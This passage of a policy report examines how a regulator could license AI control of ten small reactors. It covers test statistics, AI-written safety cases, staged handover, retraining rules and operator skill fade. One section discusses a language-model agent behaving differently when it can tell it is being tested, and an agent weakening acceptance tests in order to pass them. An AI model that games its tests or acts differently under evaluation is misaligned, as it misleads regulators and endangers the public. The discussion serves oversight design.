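The developer can also pass by testing new versions until one succeeds. Suppose it builds 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and runs 30,000 trials on each. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so on average one of the 20 will pass by luck. An application should therefore report every version the developer tested, including those it abandoned.

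### When an AI can tell a test from service

The calculation so far depends on the AI behaving the same way in tests and in real service. This is doubtful for a language-model agent, because the text it receives may contain clues about whether it is being tested.

Suppose engineers tell an agent that it is controlling a simulated reactor, but someone has connected it to a real one by mistake. The agent might send commands it would not have sent if the engineers had told it the reactor was real.

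An agent that acts on its own judgment of whether a situation is real could behave differently in a simulator than at a plant, even if its instructions are correct. It could also mistake the plant for a simulator. Thirty thousand trials without a failure would then be evidence only of how the agent behaves when it judges the situation as it did in those trials.

For now, sensible-looking written reasoning from an agent in a simulator gives a licence holder only weak evidence that the agent would behave the same way at the plant. Adelard treats it as an open question how far such reasoning shows why a model made a decision.

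This difficulty hardly arises for the model-predictive controller that suits the ten reactors, because the controller has no information about whether anyone is testing it and could not use such information.

A milder problem remains, because a learned model can pick up features of its training data that are unrelated to the task. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that should detect anomalies in X-rays but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the positive ones. A reactor model could learn to rely on the unnaturally regular noise of simulated sensors. It would then do well in every simulated trial and worse at the plant, without detecting that it was being tested.

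If a language-model agent chooses the reactor's power, Country A should give little weight to simulator runs without failures and rely on limits that the agent cannot change. Even if the controller is a simpler system, agents may have helped to build it. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. An agent that can edit a test could weaken it in order to pass, so the licence holder should keep its own acceptance tests where no agent that worked on the controller can access them.

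### When AI writes and reviews the application

AI may also have written the safety case. *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar drafted a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. The US Department of Energy, a partner in the project, says a team would typically need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

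The comparison makes the tool look somewhat better than it is, because experts had already written the safety analyses it drew on and also wrote detailed instructions for each step. Someone then has to check 208 pages. The department still sees a benefit in moving experts from drafting to reviewing, and says the tool is good at finding missing or inconsistent information in the source documents.

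The tool also had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. A chapter could give the ten reactors' shutdown limit of 650 °C as a normal operating temperature and still read well and cite a real document, and a tired reviewer might miss the error.

Other researchers want to automate the questions that follow. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, propose a system in which the regulator's software and the applicant's software exchange queries directly. It would work roughly as follows:

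1. The regulator's agent finds a gap in the application and drafts a question.
2. If the question is a formal one, a named official must sign it before it goes out. Routine requests for clarification need no signature.
3. The applicant's agent searches the company's private files and drafts an answer with citations.
4. A responsible person at the company signs anything that is legally binding.
5. Every message between the two sides goes into a permanent record that neither side can secretly alter.

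Dave and colleagues estimate that this would cut a review from 42 months to 15, and its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. If each side used AI separately, the review would still take 21 months and cost at least $54 million. Speed matters to the NRC because Executive Order 14300 limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months. It matters even more to the owner of a small reactor, who has little electricity to sell to cover the cost of a licence.

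These savings are projections, although the team has built a working pilot. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares $28 million with the $500 million that NuScale spent on its application, which would be a saving of 94%. Against the paper's own baseline, the saving is about 69%.

The evidence that most exchanges are routine is also weaker than it looks. Dave and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,236 licensing documents and found that 95% had no "blocking issue", such as a wait for a supplier's data. But an exchange that isn't delayed can still matter to safety. Most of the documents were answers to the NRC's questions, and those questions most often led the applicant to provide an analysis or revise a section. Some of that work may have been a formality, but the classification didn't measure how much.

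Critics object that engineers may understand less when licensing documents are produced faster. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, that the rush to power AI data centres is undermining nuclear regulation. In their view, engineers find problems during licensing by working through the analysis, so a tool that produces the documents without that work removes much of the documents' value.

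Bloomfield (2026) makes a similar objection in more detail in *Understanding*. A safety case exists to show that people understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for them. Automation can make the documents more consistent while the people who sign them understand less. Reviewers may not notice, because people tend to believe they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield warns that automation could merely produce "persuasive paperwork" on an industrial scale.

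Bloomfield has worked on a tool that assembles safety cases from formal rules, and is not hostile to automation. However, the paper's argument is preliminary, and some of its evidence comes from studies of programmers rather than nuclear reviewers. Human authors also produce documents that few people understand. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announces changes to British guidance after a government taskforce called for a fundamental reset of how safety cases are written. AI could help by finding the duplication, or it could make long documents so easy to produce that they grow longer.

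The human signatures in the proposed exchange only partly address the critics' concerns. They show who approved a message, but an official with 50 drafts to sign in a morning may not have understood any of them. Dave and colleagues also warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination", and they require the agents to cite a source for each binding statement. That requirement would make an invented figure easier to catch than a real figure that the agent had misunderstood.

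### Keeping the regulator independent

A regulator also needs to find mistakes that the applicant missed. Suppose the applicant's tool misses 1 error in 20 and the regulator's tool does the same. If the tools miss errors independently, 1 in 400 gets past both. If both tools use the same language model, they may miss the same errors, and nearly 1 in 20 could get through. An applicant with access to the regulator's tool could also keep rewriting its case until the tool stopped flagging problems, without making the reactor any safer.

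The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says AI is helping it strengthen its review of complex licence applications, and its September 2025 workshop included a talk on using AI to review requests to increase reactors' power. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, describes "small steps" and says going too fast would have set the agency back. The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, is seeking a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. The NRC can safely agree on file formats with applicants, but adopting their review tools could do harm. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning, since the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own staff.

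Country A's regulator can use AI to search the application and look for contradictions without giving up its independence. It should choose a different underlying model from the applicant's, keep its review tool private, and have its own engineers recalculate the most important figures, such as the switching point. Both sides should disclose which parts AI wrote. The people who sign should be able to defend the case in a meeting with the software switched off. Bloomfield suggests this as one of the tests for reviewers.

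Bloomfield also suggests giving reviewers plausible but flawed material to see whether they notice the flaws. The regulator could plant errors in a copy of the application, such as a safety limit listed as an operating temperature, and count how many its reviewers find. As with clean trials, reviewers who found all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to 1 in 10 errors of the same kind.

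## Handing over control in stages and after each software change

Even if Country A's regulator accepts the safety case for the ten reactors, that case is largely a prediction about how the AI will behave. The licence holder can test the prediction by giving the AI slightly more work each time the evidence supports it, and taking work away when it doesn't. Software updates need similar treatment, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one already tested.

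### Five stages

The AI first runs alongside the licensed operators without acting, and then advises them. Next, the AI itself sends commands to the control system, but only after a person approves each one. It then operates under supervision, and finally unattended. The counts and periods in the table are illustrative choices for the ten reactors and do not come from any regulation.

| Stage | Who has authority | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs the move | What sends the AI back |
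|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs alongside** | Licensed operator; the AI's commands go only to a file | 30,000 decisions, none of which the monitor would have blocked | Licence holder's head of operations | A command that the monitor would have blocked restarts the count |
| **Advises** | Licensed operator, who makes each change | Operators follow good advice and reject bad advice in exercises | Head of operations and regulator | Advice outside the operating envelope; operators accepting bad advice |
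| **Acts after approval** | Licensed operator, who approves each command | The reactor responds as the AI predicted; no command runs without a valid approval | Head of operations | A command that runs unapproved or differs from the approved one |
| **Supervised** | AI inside the envelope; a named licensed operator watches and can take over | A full year, including the coldest weeks; successful takeover exercises | Head of operations and regulator | An operator has to step in to prevent harm |
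| **Unattended** | AI inside the envelope; a named licensed operator is on call and in charge | Regular review | No further move | Three blocked commands in 30 days; a call that nobody answers |

Running the AI alongside the operator is cheap and harmless, but it doesn't test how the AI handles the results of its own decisions. Suppose the AI would have cut a reactor's power by 2% at six o'clock, but the licensed operator cut it by 5%. At seven o'clock the AI starts from the operator's setting. A controller that would slowly drift or swing back and forth if it were in control can therefore look excellent when engineers check it one decision at a time. The licence holder has to look for these faults in the simulator and again in the later stages.

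At the advice stage, a high acceptance rate can mean that the advice is good or that operators are accepting it without reading it. Exercises that include deliberately bad recommendations help to show which is true.

Approvals should expire. If an operator approves a power increase at 6:00 and a network fault delays the command until 6:30, the reactor's condition may have changed. An approval could cover one command at one reactor for one minute. If each of ten reactors needs one decision an hour, each of the two operators would approve five commands an hour, or one every twelve minutes, which is manageable when little else is happening.

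A supervised trial needs someone whose only job is to watch the reactor involved, so the licence holder should begin with one reactor and add a third licensed operator to the shift.

The licence holder signs off on each move to the next stage because it is accountable for the reactors. The regulator also signs off when the AI is first connected to the controls and when people first stop watching it. The developer should sign a statement of which version it supplied and which faults it knows about, but it should have no vote on moving to the next stage, since it profits from each move.

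Moving the AI back to an earlier stage should need no signature. If a licensed operator had to hold a meeting before taking the AI off the controls, some operators would wait too long. Because all ten reactors run the same software, a fault at one should stop the AI from advancing at the other nine until engineers know whether the cause was the software or something local, such as a worn sensor. The remedy also has to match the cause. When nobody answers a call, for example, the licence holder needs better staffing or a better alarm rather than a month of extra approvals.

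### Recording who is in control

Pilots hand over an aircraft with a spoken exchange. One offers control, the other says they have it, and the first confirms. They do this because an aircraft is in danger when each pilot thinks the other is flying. Likewise, software at the ten reactors should not treat a person as in control until that person accepts. Until then, the conventional control system holds the reactor steady.

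An invented record for one reactor shows what this looks like:

| Time | In control | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | AI, version 3.1 | Raises target power from 70% to 80%; monitor passes the command |
| 18:07:12 | Conventional control | Temperature reaches 625 °C; monitor disconnects the AI |
| 18:07:15 | Conventional control | System calls the licensed operator on duty |
| 18:09:40 | Licensed operator, by name | Accepts control |
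| 18:31:00 | Licensed operator, by name | Finds low coolant flow; leaves the AI off |

For two minutes and 28 seconds, neither the AI nor a person was in control. A log with only "AI" and "human" as options would show one of them in control during that time, and an investigator might then blame an operator for what happened before they accepted control.

The log should identify the AI by its exact version and settings, and the clocks at the reactor and the remote centre have to agree. The licence holder should keep a copy that neither the AI nor its developer can alter. Theos and colleagues describe a partial model, a data platform for Purdue University's research reactor that stores each signal's units, sampling rate and time, along with the component that produced it and the components that used it. Engineers can use these records to trace a bad command to a bad reading or calculation.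 The log should separately record the authority for each command, because the component that calculated a command may not have had permission to send it.

### Purdue's remote power changes

The closest nuclear example of such a handover is the test in which computers in Idaho adjusted the power of Purdue's reactor in Indiana. The reactor, PUR-1, is tiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Purdue University* page lists its power as 12 kilowatts, and Purdue's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* compares its output to that of about ten microwave ovens.

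Theos and colleagues' account of the reactor's digital twin almost certainly describes the same equipment. PUR-1's own digital control system moves its three control rods. That system sends measurements out through a one-way link, so nothing on the research network can send a command back. The experimenters' commands go to a separate rod in the reactor pool, which contains indium and has its own motor and controller. Moving this rod changes the chain reaction slightly, so the outside computers could influence the reactor's power without any access to its main controls.

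Three types of controller can move this rod: a conventional feedback loop that reacts to the gap between actual and desired power, a reinforcement-learning model, and a model-predictive controller with limits on power, the rate of power change and how far it may disturb the chain reaction. Idaho National Laboratory and its partners started with the conventional loop in the July test. This is sensible in any handover, because engineers can find faults in the link while a controller they understand is using it.

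The reactor's control cycle lasts one second. Encrypting and sending the measurements took about 390 milliseconds on average, leaving 610 milliseconds for everything else. The calculations of power and the state of the chain reaction fitted into that time, but a detailed three-dimensional display sometimes did not. When data was missing, software estimated the reactor's condition from a model until measurements returned. An AI at the ten reactors should be allowed to rely on such estimates only briefly, because the twin's predictions of power differed from the measured values by 9.2% on average over a full operating cycle.

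Nobody on site moved a rod by hand, but a licensed operator was probably at the console and able to shut the reactor down, since American research reactors normally have one there whenever they run. In this report's terms, the test was supervised operation of one small extra rod.

The NRC made its main decision years earlier. Purdue University's *Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182* (2017) asked for permission to install digital controls and make minor changes to the technical specifications (the operating limits and conditions in the licence). The NRC agreed just over two years later, on 1 April 2019, according to Power Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*. A supplier's brochure, *Digital Control System Purdue University*, says the new system kept much of the old layout so the reviewers could concentrate on what was digital.

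The laboratory reported no separate NRC approval for the 2026 test. It said only that the approach fits NRC requirements because it works alongside the safety controls rather than replacing them. Purdue may have been able to approve the test itself under the change rules described below, since the extra rod left the reactor's own controls untouched. An AI that sets the power of a commercial reactor would not leave them untouched, because its commands would reach the main rods.

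### Handovers in data centres and a chemical plant

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind had a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff applied them by hand. By 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and sent the best combination to the site. The local control system checked that combination against its own limits before applying it. Staff could end AI control at any time, and the cooling then returned to ordinary rule-based control.

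The change was made partly because staff found applying the recommendations too much work. This is a common reason to move to the next stage, but it is not evidence that doing so is safe. The average energy saving also rose from 12% to about 30% within months as the system collected more data. This was good for a data centre, but at a nuclear plant it would mean that the controller in use at the end of the period was no longer the one the regulator had examined at the start.

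The best documented case at a process plant comes from Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. As Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains, distillation there runs continuously, and changes in temperature, raw material and heat all affect quality and energy use. A reinforcement-learning system from the automation company Yokogawa took over in steps:

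- In a trial announced by Yokogawa (2022), the AI controlled part of the plant for 35 consecutive days, and the products met the required standards.
- It then controlled a distillation column for almost a year, after which ENEOS formally adopted it, as Yokogawa (2023) reported.
- It now operates two valves as a matter of routine, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

The longer trial was valuable because 35 days cannot include both summer and winter. The AI's small scope, two valves rather than the whole plant, is also instructive. Yokogawa says the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. However, all of these accounts come from the supplier or from coverage it sponsored, and they do not show how the AI would compare with a well-tuned conventional controller. A bad decision at this column mainly wastes product, so ENEOS could accept evidence that would be too weak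 for a reactor.

### Which changes need the regulator's approval

Once an AI is in service, the licence holder will want to change it. At American nuclear plants, the main rule on changes is section 50.59 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*). The rule starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows that it is safe. A modification counts as a change if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work.

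The licence holder can make a change without asking first if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, or in its consequences;
- cause more than a minimal increase in how likely equipment important to safety is to malfunction, or in the consequences of a malfunction;
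- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction of such equipment with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material; or
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

For example, changing the colour of a warning on the AI's screen would not normally need approval. Raising the monitor's switching point from 625 °C to 635 °C probably would need it, if the number is in the technical specifications. Moving from approved commands to unattended operation changes how the plant controls its power and probably the staffing plan in its licence, so the licence holder should expect to need an amendment.

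Retraining is hard to place in these categories, partly because the safety report may describe the AI only as a model that chooses a target power. A retrained model still matches that description, so an engineer could argue that nothing described in the report has changed, even though every command it gives may be different.

The criteria on malfunctions are also hard to apply. An engineer can compare the failure records of an old pump and a new one, but a newly trained model has no record, and no one can prove that it will never fail in a new way. A strict reading of the rule would therefore require an amendment for every retraining of an AI that counts as important to safety. Retraining an AI that does not count as important to safety could pass easily, even if the new model blacked out all ten towns.

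Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Each evaluation treats the results of earlier ones as part of the safety report, so it compares the new risk with the risk after the previous update, not with the original risk. If ten updates each made a malfunction 5% more likely, and the licence holder judged each increase minimal, the total increase would be 63%.

A good accident analysis removes much of this difficulty. If the analysis already assumes the most harmful commands the equipment allows, a retrained AI can't make the analysed accidents worse, and the licence holder can show this without predicting the model's behaviour. The regulator then needs a separate licence condition for what the analysis leaves out, such as how often the monitor has to intervene and whether the towns get their power.

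In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed two changes to section 50.59 in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. One would let licence holders use numerical risk estimates, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. This would help little when an AI controller is retrained, because the retrained controller has no reliable failure rate to put into the estimate.

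The other change is closer to what regulating AI requires. Power Magazine explains that a licence holder could change some of its safety analysis methods without prior approval if it used an NRC-approved programme for checking models and measuring their uncertainty. The NRC would review the checking process instead of each new model. The proposal covers only models that analyse safety, but a regulator could extend the idea to models that control reactors. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gives 31 August as the deadline for comments, and the NRC's chairman expected the final rule to reach the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

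Under Part 53, which is already in force, a licence holder may also make changes that conform to a programme document the NRC has approved, provided that they require no exemption and no change to the technical specifications (eCFR, *§ 53.1565 Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*). If the NRC were to approve a programme for updating AI, later updates could follow it without a new application each time.

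### Freeze the model, approve a range or repeat the stages

The simplest policy is to freeze the model, so that the version the regulator examined is the one that runs. Some researchers are instead developing controllers that adapt while in use. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) presents a simulated one that uses reinforcement learning to control a salt-cooled reactor and helps to schedule pump maintenance. Such a controller might cope better with ageing equipment, but a count of clean trials would mean little if the model kept changing between them.

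A frozen model can still become less accurate as fuel burns up, sensors drift and demand changes. The Purdue team found that testing before service was not enough, and that data-driven models need periodic checks against new data and sometimes recalibration or retraining. A frozen model therefore needs an expiry date, or at least an accuracy threshold that triggers a review.

Under a **pre-approved range**, the regulator agrees in advance to certain changes and to the tests that each must pass. American medical-device law already allows this through a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes its planned modifications and how it will check them. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider planned in the original assessment.

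It is hard to define the range of permitted changes to a neural network. It makes more sense to hold constant what surrounds the model, such as its inputs, permitted outputs, operating envelope and monitor, and to test how its commands change on recorded cases. Limiting how far the model's weights may move would be almost useless, because a small change in the weights can change a command a great deal. Testing on recorded cases still leaves the model untested on cases that are not in the records.

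Repeating the stages gives the strongest evidence but takes months, so it cannot be the answer to everything. The licence holder could combine the approaches:

| Change | Route |
|---|---|
| Security fix or new display, model untouched | Replay recorded inputs and confirm that every command is identical; install at one reactor first |
| Recalibration within agreed limits | Pre-approved tests, then a short period running alongside |
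| Retraining with the same inputs, outputs and envelope | Pre-approved programme that repeats the stages, with some of them shortened |
| New inputs, a wider envelope or a new type of model | Regulator's approval, then all the stages in full |

If the model itself has an urgent fault, the licence holder should take the AI off the controls and run the facility on conventional control. The repair should still pass the tests before the AI resumes control.

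### Losing the developer

ENEOS gave Yokogawa information on how the AI behaved, and Yokogawa used it to modify the model. This worked because Yokogawa was still available to make the changes. A reactor may run for decades, much longer than most AI products last, so the licence holder should expect to lose the AI's developer at some point.

Dependence on the developer begins with remote access. A live connection would let engineers in Country B bypass the licence holder's tests, and anyone who stole their passwords could use it too. The developer should instead send updates as signed files that the licence holder installs itself. Operating data can leave the reactors through a one-way link like Purdue's.

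A **hosted model** runs on the developer's own computers or in a rented cloud, and the reactors receive only its commands. The developer could replace the model overnight, and a broken cable could cut all ten reactors off from it. Purdue's test used a cloud system in another state, which was reasonable for a small rod at a research reactor. For the ten reactors, the licence holder should run a complete copy of the AI on its own equipment. This also favours model-predictive control, which needs far less computing power than a large language model.

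If the developer becomes insolvent, a local copy of the AI will keep running, but there may be nobody who can repair it. The usual protection is escrow, in which an independent party holds the source code, training data and tools and releases them if the developer fails. Deposits can be incomplete, so before relying on one, the licence holder should pay another company to rebuild the AI from it. The contract should also give the licence holder a lasting right to use and modify the software.

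A **government order** can remove an AI even when its developer is solvent and willing to keep supplying it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). A plant that depended on a hosted copy of either model would have lost it for 19 days. A local copy protects a plant less against such an order than against the developer's insolvency, because the order might forbid using the copy or forbid the developer to send repairs or advice, and the plant's regulator cannot overrule a foreign government.

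The ten reactors therefore have to be able to run without AI for as long as necessary. In 19 days the AI would have made 4,560 decisions about power. Two licensed operators could make some of them by hand, but it would be safer to have a timetable ready, with a fixed power level for each part of the day and a generous allowance for cold weather. The conventional control system would follow the timetable, and the operators would adjust it when a town needed more heat. This would waste some fuel but keep the towns heated.

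This plan requires conventional controls that work without the developer's software, licensed operators who still practise using them, and extra people the licence holder can call in during the first days. It also requires money, since fuel and staff costs will rise while a replacement AI goes through all the stages. The licence holder should switch the AI off at all ten reactors for a planned week each year, including some cold days, to find out whether the timetable works before a real withdrawal.

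### One update from delivery to service

Suppose version 3.1 runs all ten reactors unattended but is known to set power slightly too low on very cold evenings. The developer retrains the model with last winter's data and delivers version 3.2 on 1 March. The inputs, outputs, envelope and monitor stay the same, so the update falls within a programme the regulator has already approved. The licence holder wrote down the pass criteria before delivery so that nobody could relax them after seeing the results.

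1. **1 to 15 March: checks on file.** The licence holder confirms that the file is the one the developer signed. It then replays last year's 87,600 decisions through both versions. Their commands differ by more than 1% of full power in 1,314 cases. Engineers find that 1,270 of these are on cold evenings, as intended. The other 44 are on mild days when one sensor was out of service, which suggests that version 3.2 relies on that sensor more heavily. They test the failure of the sensor in the simulator, and the commands stay within limits.
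2. **15 March to 18 July: running alongside.** Version 3.1 stays in control while version 3.2 makes 30,000 decisions on file. The pass criterion is that the monitor would have blocked none of them.
3. **18 July to 15 August: advice and approval.** At one reactor, version 3.2 advises for two weeks and then acts after approval for two more.
4. **15 August to 14 September: supervised operation.** A third licensed operator watches that reactor. The licence holder also practises going back to version 3.1.
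5. **From 14 September: unattended operation.** Version 3.2 runs three reactors for 30 days and then all ten.

The whole process takes more than seven months, so the licence holder can introduce about one retrained model a year. Version 3.2 is meant to improve performance on cold evenings, but its 30,000 decisions fall between March and July. The replay covers last winter but has the same limitation as running alongside. Until version 3.2 has been through a cold spell, the licence holder should therefore require a person to approve each command whenever the outside temperature falls below the range in the trial.

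**Rollback** means returning to the earlier version. Its trigger needs to fit the target, because even an AI that meets the target will have a few commands blocked each year. If a single blocked command triggered a rollback, the licence holder would keep removing an acceptable model. Under the rule in the table of stages, the licence holder rolls back after three blocked commands in 30 days. The AI makes 7,200 decisions for the reactors in that time, so one that just meets the target would have 0.72 commands blocked on average. If failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 4%. For an AI that fails ten times as often, it is about 97%. Each blocked command still needs an investigation, since even one may reveal a serious problem.

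When the rollback trigger is met, conventional control brings each reactor to a steady condition. A licensed operator then confirms that version 3.1 has loaded with the right settings before it takes control. Version 3.1 must still be able to read the current settings and sensors, and checking this is the main reason to practise the rollback beforehand. Rolling back also restores the old version's weakness, so after a rollback in January the system would need human approval on cold evenings.

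The record of the update should contain both versions, the developer's account of the training and of any candidates it abandoned, the dated pass criteria, all results (including failures), the reasons for accepting the 44 unusual cases, and the name of each person who signed. It should also log which version or person controlled each reactor throughout. Under section 50.59, a licence holder must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, but records of tests and of changes to procedures for only five years. Country A should require the longer period for all records about the AI, because an investigator may need the test results to understand the change.

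American licence holders may also wait up to 24 months before sending the NRC a summary of changes that needed no approval. If the model is retrained once a year, the regulator could first hear of version 3.2 after its successor has entered service. Country A should ask for notice on the day a new version is delivered and again before it first controls a reactor.

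## Making sure people can take control back

A licensed operator has to take over the reactor from the AI when a faulty update is rolled back, the developer is no longer available or a blocked command is investigated. The plans for the ten reactors assume that the operator will be able to do this. But the better the AI works, the less the operator will have been doing before having to take over.

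### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, describes how automation can have the opposite of the expected result. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Automation takes away the easy parts of the job, which can make the hard parts harder.

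One reason is **loss of awareness**, which means no longer having an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. People who run a plant by hand build this picture as they make decisions about the plant. Bainbridge notes that they may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

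Watching a screen does not keep an operator's understanding of the facility up to date. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This is a problem for the supervised trial at the ten reactors, in which a third licensed operator does nothing but watch one reactor. The licence holder could replace the watcher every half hour. It could also ask the watcher to write down their own choice of power level before the screen shows the AI's, which would force them to keep thinking about the reactor.

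**Over-reliance** means accepting what an automatic system says or does without checking it properly. This is partly a reasonable response to a system that is nearly always right. Bainbridge adds that if a computer is there because it decides better and faster than a person, that person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

**Operators' skills can fade** when they spend years watching a process instead of controlling it. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. After years of watching, an expert can become inexperienced again, and will probably have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often.

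Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. The ten reactors could have the same problem, because their first licensed operators may come from conventional plants, but their successors may never have run a reactor by hand.

The paper's argument rests on other people's experiments, and the equipment it describes has long been out of use. But specialists still report the same difficulties. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human-factors psychologists at the NRC, describe long quiet periods followed by sudden peaks in mental demand. This pattern already occurs at today's plants, and they expect it to be stronger at advanced reactors. Staff at a remote centre also lose cues such as vibration and sound, so they depend entirely on their displays.

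### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. The final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, records the sequence of events to the second.

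| Time | Since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 s | Autopilot disconnects; one copilot says he has the controls and begins to raise the nose |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 2:11:37 | 1 min 32 s | The second copilot takes control; the first takes it back almost at once, without saying so |
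| 2:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. But the copilot at the controls mostly kept raising it. In less than a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

The initial fault was a wrong speed on the left-hand display, which lasted only 29 seconds. A procedure existed for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. The BEA found that they had received no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand. Both were qualified for the flight, and one had more than 6,500 flying hours.

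The handover was clear at first, when one copilot announced within moments that he had the controls. But a clear transfer of control, like the one recorded in the ten reactors' log, shows who is in charge but not whether that person understands the situation. Later the transfers also became unclear, as the copilots took control from each other.

The alarms made the situation harder to understand. A different warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, and the crew may not have recognised the stall warning through the noise. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings it depended on. When the copilot eventually lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

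The captain, with almost 11,000 flying hours, could not save the flight either. He had missed the first minute and a half, which in the BEA's view made diagnosis very difficult. Calling in a more experienced person is a common backup plan, including at the ten reactors, but that person starts out even less aware of the situation than the people already there.

More broadly, the BEA criticized the safety model for assuming that a surprised crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. A crew that failed to control the aircraft could not go on to diagnose the fault. The investigators did not attribute the crash to the crew's mistakes alone. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a French appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter in May 2026.

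### Experiments in reactor simulators

Investigators cannot learn from crashes how often people fail to take over, because they rarely study the flights on which people succeed. Researchers can compare failures and successes more fairly in simulators. The most relevant experiments come from the Halden project, which has tested how many people it takes to run several small reactors from one room.

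*Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) describes the largest of these multi-reactor tests, in which 20 licensed operators from American and Swedish plants ran six simulated reactors. Four crews had two people and four had three. Each crew worked through scenarios of about 10 to 20 minutes, which began with a quiet period and then added planned tasks and faults at several reactors.

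In one scenario, a reactor's power began to rise abnormally. Every three-person crew noticed within seconds on the large shared display, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. The three-person crews could usually spare someone to watch all six reactors, while the two-person crews relied more on alarms. As the work became harder, members of the two-person crews also stopped checking each other's actions.

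Crews of both sizes disliked handling several failures at once and preferred to finish one task before starting another. They also tended to talk less as the work became more complicated, which sometimes led to wrong assumptions about who was doing what.

These results are a warning for a centre where two people look after ten reactors, but they do not establish a safe crew size. The study had only eight crews, none of the operators had run several reactors before, and the scenarios always came in the same order. People with months of practice might do better, but these operators knew they were being tested and that something would probably go wrong, which would have helped them stay alert.

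Earlier experiments do not consistently favour larger crews. In a study that the NRC published in 2000, crews of four did better than crews of three at a conventional plant. At a simulated plant with passive safety features, which work without pumps or human action, crews of two did better than crews of four. The researchers attributed the difference to the control rooms, which suited different crew sizes. In a 2010 experiment, three-person crews performed tasks better when running one nuclear process than when running two, but were more aware of the situation when running two. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that the crews may have sacrificed some tasks to keep an overview.

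A small Halden study from 2019 was more encouraging. *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) reports that two people, tested separately, each ran three simulated reactors. Their workload rose when several reactors needed attention, but they completed their tasks and never confused one reactor with another. The team had expected mix-ups and warned against concluding much from two participants.

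Halden has also tested over-reliance directly. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a computerised procedure that marked each step with a green tick if the plant met the required condition and a red cross if it did not. The researchers made some marks wrong. Participants caught the false crosses, which stop the work and make people look for a reason, but missed the false ticks, which let them carry on.

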